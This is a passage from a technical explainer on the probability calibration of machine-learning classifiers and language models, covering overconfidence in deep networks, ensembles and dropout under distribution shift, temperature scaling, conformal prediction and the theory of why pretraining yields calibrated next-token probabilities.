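Twelve years later, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that neural networks no longer gave good probabilities. The paper compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet classified more photographs correctly, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, and its average confidence was far above its accuracy. On most of the paper's other image and text datasets, modern networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

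Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by varying properties of the networks separately. ECE rose when they made a network deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They describe a plausible mechanism, though they don't claim that these changes cause overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

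This happened in a 110-layer network. Late in training, its log loss on test images rose while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping training when log loss was lowest would have produced a less accurate classifier.

However, overconfidence did not keep growing as models became more accurate. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two of the newest families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Unlike ResNets and LeNet, neither relies on convolution, which slides small filters across an image.

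Model size did not explain the difference. Within most families, larger models were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, but no older family matched Vision Transformers in both accuracy and calibration at any size. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-based model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After they corrected for average overconfidence, the ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

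One study concluded, mostly by ruling out other explanations, that architecture is probably a major factor in calibration. Training method also seems to matter, since models pretrained without labels or with noisy ones were worse calibrated than ResNets of similar accuracy trained on proper labels.

Minderer and colleagues also encountered the problems with ECE. Among their ResNet-based models, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models had a higher or lower ECE. The ranking of the families was more robust, as it was much the same under Brier score and log loss.

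They also asked which of two models a user should prefer if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. In their example, one model's error rate was 0.08 lower and the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. For a user who can set aside uncertain cases at a fixed penalty, the more accurate model gave a lower loss unless she set aside more than 70% of them.

### The same technique on different data

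A technique's typical distortion can change with the data. Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, tested five techniques on an artificial problem with ten features, in which the class depends only on whether the first two add up to more than 1. They also tested them on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants classed as good or bad risks. The ECEs before any correction were:

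| Technique | Artificial problem | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.024 | 0.185 |
| Neural network | 0.026 | 0.226 |
| Random forest | 0.173 | 0.049 |
| Logistic regression | 0.134 | 0.062 |
| Support vector machine | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The two best techniques on the artificial problem were the two worst on German Credit. This is probably because the artificial problem involves no chance, so probabilities near 0% and 100% are correct and a random forest's less extreme ones are wrong. When Sinaga and Nair removed the eight irrelevant features, the forest's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.071, as one would expect if noisy trees were moving its average away from 0% and 100%. Logistic regression probably did badly because a penalty on large weights kept its curve too gradual for such a sharp boundary.

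Loan repayment, by contrast, depends heavily on factors missing from the records. XGBoost and the neural network could fit chance patterns in the training data and become overconfident, while the forest's less extreme probabilities suited the problem. Since 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, a forecaster who gave everyone 70% would have a Brier score of 0.21. XGBoost scored 0.237 and the neural network 0.266, so their probabilities, used without adjustment, were worse than this constant forecast. The test sets contained at most 200 applicants each, too few to rank the other three techniques, but the gap between those three and the two overconfident ones is too large to be noise.

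A broader comparison shows that boosted trees have improved since 2005. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers by log loss on a collection of real two-class problems, without correcting their probabilities. TabICL, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, had the best average rank, 2.5, followed by CatBoost, a modern form of boosted trees, at 3.8. Modern boosting programs usually minimise log loss directly, which helps them in this ranking.

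Naive Bayes was still near the bottom, and so was a plain neural network. Both tended to do worse than a constant forecast. Knowing that a classifier is a neural network is therefore not enough to predict how good its probabilities will be.

### Averaging over several models

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the training data, but many other settings of the weights would fit about as well. These settings mostly give similar answers on familiar inputs but may give very different ones on an unfamiliar input. The softmax probability from a single network doesn't reflect these differences. Several methods try to capture this epistemic uncertainty by averaging the predictions from many settings.

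Bayesian neural networks do this most directly. They begin with a distribution over possible weights $\theta$, called the prior, and use the training data $D$ to shift it towards weights that explain the data well. The prediction is an average over all settings, weighted by their probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Nobody can exactly compute the Bayesian average over all possible weights for a network with millions of them. A common approximation, variational inference, replaces each weight with a bell curve and learns the curve's centre and width. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of weights from these curves, runs the network with each and averages the results. The method doubles the storage, because each weight now needs two numbers, and it requires a different training procedure from the start.

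Dropout was originally a way to prevent overfitting. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and normally the whole network is active after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on when making predictions, running each input many times and averaging the outputs. They interpreted this as an approximation to a Bayesian neural network. The method needs no extra storage or training, but the network must have been trained with dropout, and the user must be able to switch dropout on when making predictions.

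A deep ensemble is several networks with the same architecture, each trained on all of the data from different random starting weights. The prediction is the average of their probabilities. The method works with any architecture, but an ensemble of five needs five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage.

The individual probabilities contain more information than their average. For $M$ networks with probabilities $p_m$ and average $\bar p$,

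$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose five networks give a patch a 95%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 10% chance of success. The average is 55%, which gives the outcome a variance of about 0.25, and about half of that comes from disagreement between the networks. If all five had given 55%, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. The engineer has more reason to collect further data when the networks disagree. However, the share of variance due to disagreement is only an estimate, because all five networks can make the same mistake.

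### What happens when the data change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested these methods under distribution shift, using images, news articles, advertising clicks and DNA sequences. They distorted the test pictures in two of the image datasets with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested a single network with temperature scaling, a simple correction to the network's confidence, fitted on undistorted images.

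Both accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased, but by very different amounts. These are the ECEs for the median distorted test set and for the upper quartile, the level that a quarter of the distorted sets exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
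| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian network | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage was greatest under strong distortion. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the extra weights alone do not explain the advantage. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain.

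The Bayesian network did best on a simple set of handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting the method to work on larger problems. Their ImageNet results don't include it, and even for CIFAR-10 they had to redesign parts of the network and remove batch normalisation.

Ensembles did not perform best on every dataset. In the advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues simulated change by replacing categories with random new ones. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085, compared with 0.097 for the single network and 0.100 for the ensemble. The ensemble had a better Brier score than dropout until more than about 60% of the categories had changed. Temperature scaling made the single network's Brier score worse.

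The methods did even worse on inputs that belong to none of the classes. Most gave confident answers when a digit classifier received pictures of letters. In a test that mixed DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

Ovadia and colleagues also found that methods with better calibration on ordinary test data were usually no better calibrated under distribution shift. However, when Minderer and colleagues later compared architectures, the families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary photographs also had the best combination on drawings, sculptures and other unusual images. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than small ones on ordinary images but better calibrated under heavy distortion.

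More recent tests mostly confirm the advantage of ensembles. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), deep ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than dropout and than BatchEnsemble, a method that saves computing resources by sharing most weights among its members. Dropout had an ECE of 0.021 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but 0.251 on the most heavily corrupted ones.

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, combined the two approaches by building ensembles of Bayesian neural networks. Large ensembles of ordinary networks did better than these Bayesian ensembles on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found a trade-off between calibration on familiar images and calibration on shifted ones, across models of different sizes.

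Ensembles also depend on their members disagreeing more where their errors are larger. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measured the correlation between the spread of predictions and the size of the errors. For an ensemble of five networks, it was 0.83 under strong shift but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild shift, where the networks had probably converged on nearly the same solution. For dropout, it was between 0.21 and 0.45 at all three levels of shift.

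*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added artificial clouds to satellite images. Models pretrained on satellite data had an average ECE of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for general-purpose image models. Ensembles reduced the error, but much of it remained.

### Who can use which method

*A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that work on a finished model from those that need several runs with random elements or knowledge of the model's weights. Someone who only receives a hosted model's outputs cannot turn on its dropout or train four more copies to form an ensemble of five. Asking a hosted language model the same question five times is not equivalent to using such an ensemble, because every answer comes from the same weights.

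| Technique | Source of the probability | Typical distortion | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Product of one factor per feature | Too close to 0% and 100% when features overlap | Output probabilities |
| Support vector machine | Rescaled distance from a boundary | Too close to the middle | Output scores |
| Boosted trees | Weighted sum of the trees' outputs | Classic versions too close to the middle; modern ones often good, but can be overconfident on noisy data | Output probabilities |
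| Random forest | Average over the trees | Too close to the middle when the trees are noisy | Output probabilities |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of features, passed through a curve | Small if the curve fits the data | Output probabilities |
| Neural network with softmax | Exponentials of the class scores, scaled to add up to 100% | Often overconfident, depending on architecture and training; worse under shift | Output probabilities |
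| Bayesian neural network | Average over weights drawn from a learned distribution | Less overconfident than a single network under shift, but hard to train at scale | Control of architecture and training; about twice the storage; several runs per prediction |
| Dropout at test time | Average over runs with random parts switched off | Good on familiar data, poor under strong shift | A network trained with dropout, and control over how it runs; several runs per prediction |
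| Deep ensemble | Average over separately trained networks | Usually the smallest under shift, but still present | Several training runs; storage and computing time for every network |

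## Can past results correct any model's probabilities?

Suppose a coding agent gave several hundred patches a 90% chance of working, but only 70% of them worked. An engineer can read its next 90% as 70% without knowing how the agent arrived at that number. Post-hoc calibration does this systematically by fitting a mapping from a model's scores to the success rates observed on held-out cases, which the model did not see in training. The model stays unchanged, so the procedure should work equally well for a random forest, a neural network or a program whose internals are hidden.

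### Fitting the mapping

Histogram binning sorts the held-out cases into bins by score and replaces each score with its bin's success rate. The user has to choose the bins, whereas isotonic regression finds them from the data. It fits the step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out outcomes, under the constraint that the function never decreases as the score rises.

In one hypothetical example, six past patches had stated probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and only those at 60%, 90% and 95% worked. The patch at 60% did better than those at 70% and 80%, so isotonic regression merges these three into one step with a success rate of 33%. It maps 50% to 0%, and 90% or more to 100%. Six patches are too few to justify a 0% or a 100%, so the method needs many held-out cases.

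John Platt proposed a more rigid mapping in 1999 for the scores of support vector machines. Platt scaling passes the score $z$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ minimise log loss on the held-out cases. Fitting two constants takes far less data than fitting a free-form step function, but the corrected probabilities are poor if the true success rate doesn't follow such a curve.

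Temperature scaling has a single constant, $T$, and divides all of a network's class scores by it before the softmax:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a classifier reads an error report and has to name the faulty module. It scores the login module 3, the database module 1 and the network module 0.

| Temperature | Login | Database | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
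| 1 (no change) | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

Login has the highest probability at every temperature, so changing $T$ can't affect the classifier's accuracy. We again choose $T$ by minimising log loss on held-out cases, which takes a fraction of a second.

Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on the overconfident networks of 2017. Their comparison included matrix scaling, which replaces the single temperature with a full table of weights that mixes the scores of all classes. These are some of the ECEs:

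| Dataset and network | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 16.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.9% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| Bird species, ResNet | 9.2% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 6.3% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 2.0% | – |
| News articles, averaging network | 8.0% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 9.1% |

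Matrix scaling did so badly because it overfitted. For 100 classes it has about 10,000 weights, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. When they fitted a separate constant for each class instead, the constants came out nearly equal. These networks were overconfident in much the same way for every class, so one constant for all classes could remove most of the error.

The theory favours binning, though. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that histogram binning with $K$ fixed bins and $n$ held-out cases leaves an average ECE of at most $\sqrt{K/(2n)}$, whatever the model and the data. With 10 bins, that is 7% for 1,000 cases and 2.2% for 10,000. Temperature scaling can't have this kind of guarantee if the model's outputs vary continuously, however much data there is, because each corrected value may still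 occur only once. People who use it rely on its record in experiments like the one above.

### Why the mapping cannot add discrimination

A strictly increasing mapping keeps every pair of cases in the same order, so AUROC does not change. It can reduce the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition to zero, but it does not change the resolution term, because cases that had the same value before the mapping still have the same value after it.

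Two patches at 90% will therefore get the same corrected number, even if one changes a single well-tested line and the other rewrites the login service. A mapping with flat steps can also lose information. Forecaster C ranked every failure above every success. Isotonic regression can't reverse that order, so its best fit gives all ten tasks 60%, the same as forecaster A.

Temperature scaling with three or more classes is a small exception, because the top class's new probability also depends on how the other classes split the remaining probability. With scores of 2, 0 and −10, the top class gets 88%, and with scores of 2.8, 0 and 0, it gets 89%. At a temperature of 2, these become 73% and 67%, which reverses the order of the two cases. Such reversals can slightly raise or lower AUROC.

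Correcting an overconfident model this way usually lowers its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* and predict a separate temperature for each input. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) also fits a temperature to each input, and these temperatures varied widely. Both methods can change how inputs rank by confidence because they use more information than a single confidence number, which makes each correction a small predictor of success in its own right.

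### Sets of answers with a fixed error rate

Conformal prediction uses held-out results to produce a set of answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the theory. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose the engineer has 99 past error reports whose faulty module is known, and she will accept an error rate of 10%.

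1. She runs the classifier on each report and records one minus the probability it gave to the right module. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. She sorts the 99 scores and takes the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\alpha$ the error rate. Here this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new report, she scores every module in the same way and keeps those that score 0.85 or less, which are the modules with a probability of at least 15%.

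If the classifier gives the three modules 84%, 11% and 4%, the set contains only login. If it gives them 63%, 23% and 14%, the set contains login and database. With fewer than nine held-out reports, the position in step 2 would lie beyond the end of the list, so she would have to return every module.

The guarantee, for a new input $X$ with right answer $Y$ and set $C(X)$, is

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\Pr\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

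where the upper limit assumes no tied scores. The proof is short. Place the new report's score, for its right module, among the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new report from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right module whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. The quality of the classifier doesn't enter into the argument.

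The correction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases would have been equally probable in any other order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. If the company has redesigned its database since the engineer collected her records, the new report is not a draw from the same source.

The 90% is also an average over the held-out cases she might have collected. With any particular 99 cases, the true coverage (the share of sets containing the right answer) will usually be between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 held-out cases, which narrows the range to roughly 88% to 92%.

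The coverage guarantee also averages over new cases, which matters more. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, overall coverage is exactly 90%. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. The engineer could fit a separate threshold for each group she knows about, such as web and mobile users, if she has enough held-out reports from each.

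The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that a particular set is right. Suppose 60% of the sets contain one module and are right 84% of the time, while the other 40% contain several and are right 99% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but an engineer who assumes a 90% chance that the module in a one-module set is at fault is overconfident, because the chance is only 84%.

### What the scores contribute

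Zhou and colleagues object that self-estimates usually depend on the learning technique. Conformal prediction partly answers this objection, because its guarantee holds for any technique and doesn't require the model to output probabilities. For example, it works for a route planner that outputs only a travel time. If the 90th smallest of the planner's 99 past errors was 12 minutes, its next estimate plus or minus 12 minutes has the same 90% guarantee.

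The guarantee's usefulness depends entirely on the scores. Imagine that forecasters A and B behaved over 99 patches as they did on the ten tasks earlier, with "works" and "fails" as the two possible answers. A gives every patch 60% for "works" and 40% for "fails". For an error rate of 10%, the rule keeps any answer with at least 40%, so every set contains both answers. These sets always include the correct answer, but they don't help the engineer. B's rule also keeps answers with at least 40%, but "fails" gets only 10% at B's 90% patches and drops out. The engineer gets only "works" for those six tenths of the patches and both answers for the rest.

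The guarantee holds even if the scores are random. With ten possible answers and a 90% target, the sets would meet the target without any knowledge of the question, by containing about nine of the ten answers on average.

The choice of score also affects which groups of inputs have the most errors. Keeping every answer above a fixed probability gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to include the correct answer too rarely for hard groups and too often for easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this imbalance. They add answers in order of probability, most likely first, until the sum reaches a threshold fitted on the held-out cases, so hard inputs get larger sets.

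### Language models have no fixed list of answers

Conformal prediction applies directly to multiple-choice questions, because the model can score every option. It also applies to the next token, because the vocabulary lists every possible token. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the long tail of unlikely tokens makes these sets large, and shrinks them by masking part of the vocabulary. But knowing that a set contains the next token gives little information about whether the finished answer will be right.

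When a model writes a whole answer, there are too many possible answers to list. One workaround is to sample several answers to each question and choose the prediction set from among them. Some error rates then can't be guaranteed, because all the samples for a question may be wrong. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable rate from held-out questions. If all the samples are wrong on 14 of 99 questions, no rule for choosing among samples can guarantee an error rate much below 14%.

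Above that floor, the method scores each sample by the model's token probabilities and its agreement with the other samples. It then picks the strictest cutoff that keeps misses on held-out questions within a limit, which for a 20% error rate and 99 questions is 19 misses. In tests with five language models on six tasks, the resulting answer sets met every target error rate above the floor. The guarantee still depends on someone correctly judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

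Such results are easy to misread if they leave out questions where no sampled answer is right. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) separates coverage over all questions from coverage over those with at least one right sample. If 80% of questions have a right sample and the method covers 90% of those, the set contains a right answer for only 72% of all questions.

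A long answer can mix true and false claims, so in 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto proposed deleting the doubtful ones. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a scoring program rates each one. Suppose four claims score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the one at 0.6 is false. The lowest cutoff that removes it is 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.3. The method finds this cutoff for each of 99 held-out answers and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold for new answers. At least 90% of the filtered answers should then contain no false claims.

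Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on biographies, maths problems and search questions, giving the language models reference texts to work from. At strict targets, many of the filtered answers were empty or too thin to be useful. An empty answer still meets the target because it contains no false claim. Larger language models were not reliably better at scoring claims. On biographies, a small model trained to check whether a text supports a statement scored claims as well as the language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

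Deleting claims can also damage the rest of the answer. In a chain of reasoning, a true step may make no sense without the one before it, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. A language model could rewrite those claims into fluent text, but it might invent new ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) therefore avoids deletion and instead uses the held-out data to make the model sample whole answers from a region where confidence is high.

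### When the correction expires

These methods all assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. A conformal threshold is as vulnerable to distribution shift as temperature scaling, which Ovadia and colleagues tested on distorted images.

Chen and colleagues set a claim-filtering threshold using claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially in maths. It also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the held-out data used to set the threshold brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty.

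The guarantee can fail even when the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights, which operators often reduce to save memory. They tested eight language models of up to about 7 billion parameters in twelve settings, combining three levels of precision with four temperatures, with a coverage target of 90%.

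These are the average coverages when the models ran at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5:

| Benchmark | Threshold from the same setting | Average over the other eleven settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (topic labels) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

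In the three-module example, suppose the engineer fitted her 15% cutoff at a temperature of 2, where the database module gets 23% and is included in the set. If someone then runs the classifier at 0.5, the same scores give the database 2%, and it drops out. The set is now wrong whenever the fault is in the database, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. Lowering the temperature moves probability away from the lower-ranked modules, and a cutoff fitted at a higher temperature doesn't account for this.

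Lower precision also caused failures, and their severity was hard to predict. On DBPedia-14, with the precision fixed and the results averaged over running temperatures, mismatched thresholds gave one model 92% coverage and another 57%. We have even less reason to expect an old threshold to hold after an update changes the model's weights. Users of a hosted model may not know when its provider has changed it.

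The obvious remedy is to collect new held-out results after every change. If the mix of inputs is all that has changed, and someone can estimate how, another option is weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to the held-out cases most like the new ones. For operators who expect to switch settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested fitting a threshold for each setting and always using the most permissive one. This restored 90% coverage in nearly every test but made the sets larger. Mixing held-out results from all twelve settings was much less effective, and coverage on MMLU-Pro reached only 68.6%.

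## Why are pretrained language models calibrated?

Base language models are usually well calibrated about the next token, even without recalibration on held-out data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested 23 base models from the Pythia and Qwen families, with 14 million to 72 billion parameters, on web pages collected in August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data. It compared each model's confidence in its most likely token with how often that token came next, and found ECEs between 0.4% and 1.6%. For comparison, Guo and colleagues' ResNet on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 1.3% after temperature scaling.

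Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to improve the probabilities of 45 base models with post-hoc corrections. Adjusting the top token's probability lowered the log loss on separate text by at most 0.044%, and adjusting the whole distribution lowered it by less than 0.34%. The models had almost no error that these simple corrections could fix, though a more elaborate correction might fix errors that these missed.

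### Why the loss favours observed frequencies

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is log loss applied to the whole vocabulary. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context token $j$ comes next with frequency $p_j$, and the model gives it probability $q_j$. The average loss is then

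$$-\sum_j p_j\ln q_j=\underbrace{-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j}_{\text{entropy of the text}}+\underbrace{\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}}_{\text{divergence of the model from the text}}$$

The model can't change the entropy of the text, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so cross-entropy is a proper loss (also called a proper scoring rule). *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that this objective promotes calibration if the training data are representative of the task.

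That conclusion does not yet follow, because no real model reaches the true frequencies. Most long contexts occur only once, so the model has to guess from similar ones. A model can also be calibrated while very far from the optimum. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that, much like forecaster A, ignores the context and always outputs each token's overall frequency. So we still need to explain why training that stops short of the optimum should produce a calibrated model.

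Suppose a model gives its top choice 70% in a large set of cases but is right in only 60% of them. Counting just two outcomes, right and wrong, its average loss is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.7+0.4\ln 0.3)=0.696$$

If the network gave 60% instead of 70%, the loss would be 0.673. This improvement requires no new information about any of the cases, because the network only has to output 60% wherever it would have output 70%. If that change is easy to learn, training should already have made it.

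Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) formalized this argument in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction based only on its forecast can lower its expected proper loss. If the cases given 70% succeed 60% of the time, replacing 70% with 60% lowers the loss. If they succeed 70% of the time, no other number does better, because the loss is proper. They also proved a version for imperfect calibration that considers only corrections that change gradually with the forecast. If no such correction can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

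Minimising a proper loss doesn't guarantee that a model passes this test. Błasiok and colleagues construct an example in which logistic regression fails badly. Half of the cases are failures, with a feature spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are successes, with the feature spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, the chance of success is 50%. But the S-shaped curve with the lowest log loss rises steadily across this range, reaching about 80% just below 1. Always predicting 50% would be calibrated, but it would have a higher loss.

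Logistic regression can't make this correction because it can only produce S-shaped curves, and the corrected forecasts don't form one. A deep network can represent a simple correction with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore argue, informally, that a network trained until its loss can't easily be reduced further should be close to calibrated.

The gains have to be on new data, though. Guo and colleagues, for instance, kept training their 110-layer network after its log loss on test images had begun to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care mostly about the error rate. Many language models are also trained on each text only once, which keeps the training loss close to the loss on new text.

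### The limits of next-token calibration

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. When training has converged, a small change of temperature can't lower the loss. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that this condition alone implies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln q(y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_j q_j\ln q_j\Bigr]$$

The left side is the model's actual loss on the text, where $y$ is the token that came next. The right side is the model's entropy, which is the loss it would have if tokens followed its probabilities. The two sides matched closely for the OLMo 2 and Pythia models after pretraining. A small model with a high loss therefore spreads its probability widely instead of being overconfident on average.

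Whether the equality holds depends on the text. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example responses, trains the model with the same cross-entropy loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that after this stage, the equality held on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data.

Calibration also fails when a base model writes at length. In pretraining, the model only sees human text as context, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave models the first 128 tokens of an encyclopedia article, a story or a program and let them continue it to a total of up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy per token rose as the generated text got longer, while the loss on the human originals stayed flat or fell slightly. A plausible cause is that the model sometimes samples a rare token,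 which creates a context unlike its training data and makes more odd tokens likely.

Larger models had this problem almost as badly as smaller ones, except on code. In the more recent model families that Cao and colleagues tested, doubling a model's size reduced the error on ordinary text by only about 9%. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold would require a model about 50 million times as large. Good calibration on individual tokens therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on whole answers.

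### From wordings to answers

Suppose someone asks a model where the composer Handel was born. It may reply "Halle", "He was born in Halle" or "Handel's birthplace was Halle, in Germany". Nakkiran and colleagues define a function $B$ that assigns every reply $z$ to a question $x$ to one answer, so that all three of these replies become "Halle". The model's probability for answer $k$ is the sum over all its wordings:

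$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's semantic confidence. Researchers can't list every possible wording of an answer, so they estimate it by asking the question many times. If 35 of 50 replies mean Halle, 10 mean Leipzig and 5 mean London, the semantic confidence is about 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. Semantic entropy, which is used to detect likely errors, also groups replies by meaning.

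Pretraining rewards predicting the exact next token, and no part of the loss refers to the meaning of a reply, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be semantically calibrated. But the 70% and 60% example also applies here. If the model has a semantic confidence of 70% on many questions and is right on 60% of them, we can multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.643, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 100%. This lowers the top answer from 70% to 60% and keeps the relative probabilities of its wordings. The average cross-entropy per question drops by 0.023, the difference between 0.696 and 0.673, no matter how many wordings there are.

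A general correction of this kind multiplies the probability of each wording of the top answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $c$ is the semantic confidence and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A model is locally loss-optimal if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its average cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any model, grouping function and distribution of questions, local loss optimality is equivalent to perfect semantic calibration. They also prove that, under a suitable definition of closeness, a model is close to locally loss-optimal exactly when it is close to perfectly semantically calibrated.

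### The conjectured part

The equivalence leaves open whether pretraining produces a locally loss-optimal model. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that no easily learned correction would reduce the model's loss after pretraining, because the model would already have learned it. This assumption has partial support from an earlier theorem about training networks somewhat larger than a correction requires, but nobody has proved it for language models.

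Whether a correction is easy to learn is a separate problem, because a language model can only change its answers by changing its next-token probabilities. Let $g_i$ be the chance that a reply will end up giving the top answer once it has got as far as token $z_i$. The correction then becomes

$$\tilde p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\;\propto\;p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau(c)}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

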